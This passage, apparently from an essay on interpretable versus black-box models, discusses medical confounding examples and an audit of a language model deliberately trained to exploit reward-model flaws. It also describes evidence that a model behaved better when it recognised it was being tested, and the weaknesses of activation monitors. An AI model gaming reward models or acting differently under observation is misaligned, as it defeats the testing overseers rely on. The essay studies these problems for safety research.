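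Neither law forbids black boxes, so both are much weaker than the mandate Rudin proposed. They could still push companies toward the interpretable models she favors. A bank that can't say concisely how its network treated an applicant is in breach of the GDPR even if the network is accurate, and it could avoid the problem by using a points rule.

### When accuracy seems to be enough

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about solid evidence that a system is accurate than about how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Trials showed that it worked, whereas many treatments based on convincing theories turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital choosing between a well-tested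 black box and a less accurate model it understands should usually pick the black box.

This is a strong argument when the test resembles the system's eventual use. Rudin answers that medical data are full of confounding, where something irrelevant to the illness is correlated with it. Her example is the x-ray network that picked up on the word "portable".

An invented example shows why ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose a hospital x-rays 200 very sick patients with a portable machine, 160 of whom have pneumonia, and 800 others with a fixed machine, 80 of whom have it. A network that used only the word "portable" to diagnose pneumonia would be right about 160 + 720 = 880 patients, or 88%. Testing it on new patients from the same hospital would give about the same figure. At a second hospital with the same rate of pneumonia but only portable machines, the network would diagnose pneumonia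 in everyone and be right only 24% of the time.

London's defenders can rightly reply that the second hospital should have tested the network before using it. The test would have revealed the failure but not its cause, which the developers need to know to repair the network or to predict where else it will fail.

A case from the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, shows how a readable model helps in high-stakes use. Researchers were predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and a rule-learning system concluded that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Doctors could spot the problem because they could read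 the rule, and the researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern.

Testing on past records would not have exposed that fault, because asthma patients in the records did die less often. A trial might have exposed it, but patients would have been harmed.

Rudin gives another example in which outsiders could see an error but not its cause. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a secret model from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as good for outdoor activities. Other models rated it as dangerous, and people reported ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out what went wrong. Researchers with access to the model could at least have tried to find out, even if it was a neural network.

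For tables of meaningful variables, an interpretable model is usually better for finding faults, because experts can criticise every line of it. Rudin also told AIhub that comparing many good models shows which variables all of them need. If the bank found equally accurate models that ignored postcodes, it would know it did not need them. Tracing a circuit in one network could show only that this network uses postcodes.

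### Auditing a model with a planted fault

Engineers looking for faults in a language model have no equally capable interpretable model to use instead. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of whether evidence from inside the model helps them, a blind exercise at Anthropic.

Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden aim. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their language model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It began exploiting others too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward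 models.

Four teams who had not been told about the model's hidden aim had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to make the model misbehave.

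The result supports giving auditors more access, but it is weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. The training data contained documents that described the flaws, and an auditor who found them would have needed little else. An ordinary model might have acquired a bad goal without any training document describing it.

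The auditors also used interpretability in a way that Rudin's fidelity dilemma hardly affects. A feature that appeared to represent flaws in reward models gave a team something to look for, and the team could then confirm its suspicion in other ways. A misleading feature would have wasted some of their time. The risk is greater when auditors find nothing, because they may wrongly conclude that the model has no problems.

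### What tests can't show about a general-purpose model

Suppose a company puts a language model through 10,000 realistic tests and it does nothing dangerous. If the model's true rate of dangerous behaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.0003. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. With a million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 300 dangerous ones daily.

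The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures don't reliably handle deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under supervision while pursuing some other goal. This possibility makes London's standard hard to apply, because a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas aspirin works the same way in a trial as outside it.

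Anthropic examined this possibility in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers found internal representations connected with this suspicion and suppressed them while the model was running. It then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

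The experiment required access to the model's internals, but the researchers only needed to know where to intervene, not how the model recognised a test. They also could not be sure that they had completely removed that recognition. The result is useful evidence about one concern, but it falls far short of proving that the model is safe.

Barez and colleagues, who want mechanistic interpretability to succeed, say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence, based on partial or mistaken understanding, among the field's risks, as Rudin does in her warning about explanations.

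### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

A company might instead monitor its model's activations while people use it and raise an alarm when a user seems to intend harm. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders work well for this.

One study compared a linear probe on all the activations in a layer with the same kind of classifier restricted to k features of a sparse autoencoder. With k equal to 1 or 20, a person could read the name of every feature the classifier used, which isn't possible with thousands of raw activations.

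The linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data, including attempts to trick the model. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

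In this case, the more readable classifier was less accurate, especially where accuracy matters most. Rudin's claim is about tables of meaningful variables, so this result doesn't contradict it. Under her mandate, the company could keep the linear probe.

AI Frontiers lists this result among the failures of mechanistic interpretability. It does count against sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's researchers decided to give lower priority. But the simple probe also uses the network's activations, so white-box access was useful even though breaking those activations into readable features was not.

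A monitor also needs to be extremely accurate, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The company could pass flagged requests to a slower, more careful check, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of bad intent. If it closed someone's account because of an alarm, that person would have as good a claim to an explanation as CK, and a linear probe wouldn't provide one.

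### The pragmatic turn

Results like these changed many researchers' goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They now start from a specific safety problem, choose a task where they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. If asking the model a question or training a linear probe works as well as tracing a circuit, they use the simpler method. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as one example of the approach.

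The change is widespread but not universal. Barez and colleagues list six current approaches, including pragmatic interpretability and the more ambitious search for complete understanding. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 papers on finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour and adjusting them. They criticise earlier reviews for treating the field as an observational science and neglecting its practical uses. OpenAI's work on sparse models still aims at circuits that people can fully understand.

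Krueger doubted that people could understand a capable network by taking it apart, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that any short account could cover one. Nanda's team of pragmatic researchers doesn't claim to have proved either point, but it no longer wants its work to depend on these critics being wrong. The team agrees with Greenblatt, who argued in 2022 that partial evidence about a model could be worth having.

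For much of their work, they also give up the claim that distinguished mechanistic interpretability from post-hoc explanation. A circuit was supposed to be more trustworthy than a surrogate because it showed the steps the network actually took. A probe for harmful intent shows no steps. Its users trust it because it did well in tests, so they are applying London's standard to a tool for examining the model instead of to the model itself.

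Rudin's worry about confounded data therefore also applies to these tools. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect lies, using false statements that they instructed a model to make. The probe might learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. It would then score well on every test built the same way but miss lies the model told without being instructed to. To find out what the probe detects, researchers would have to test it on lies that arose differently or work out what the activations it reads represent. The second option is the kind of reverse engineering that the pragmatic approach tries to avoid.
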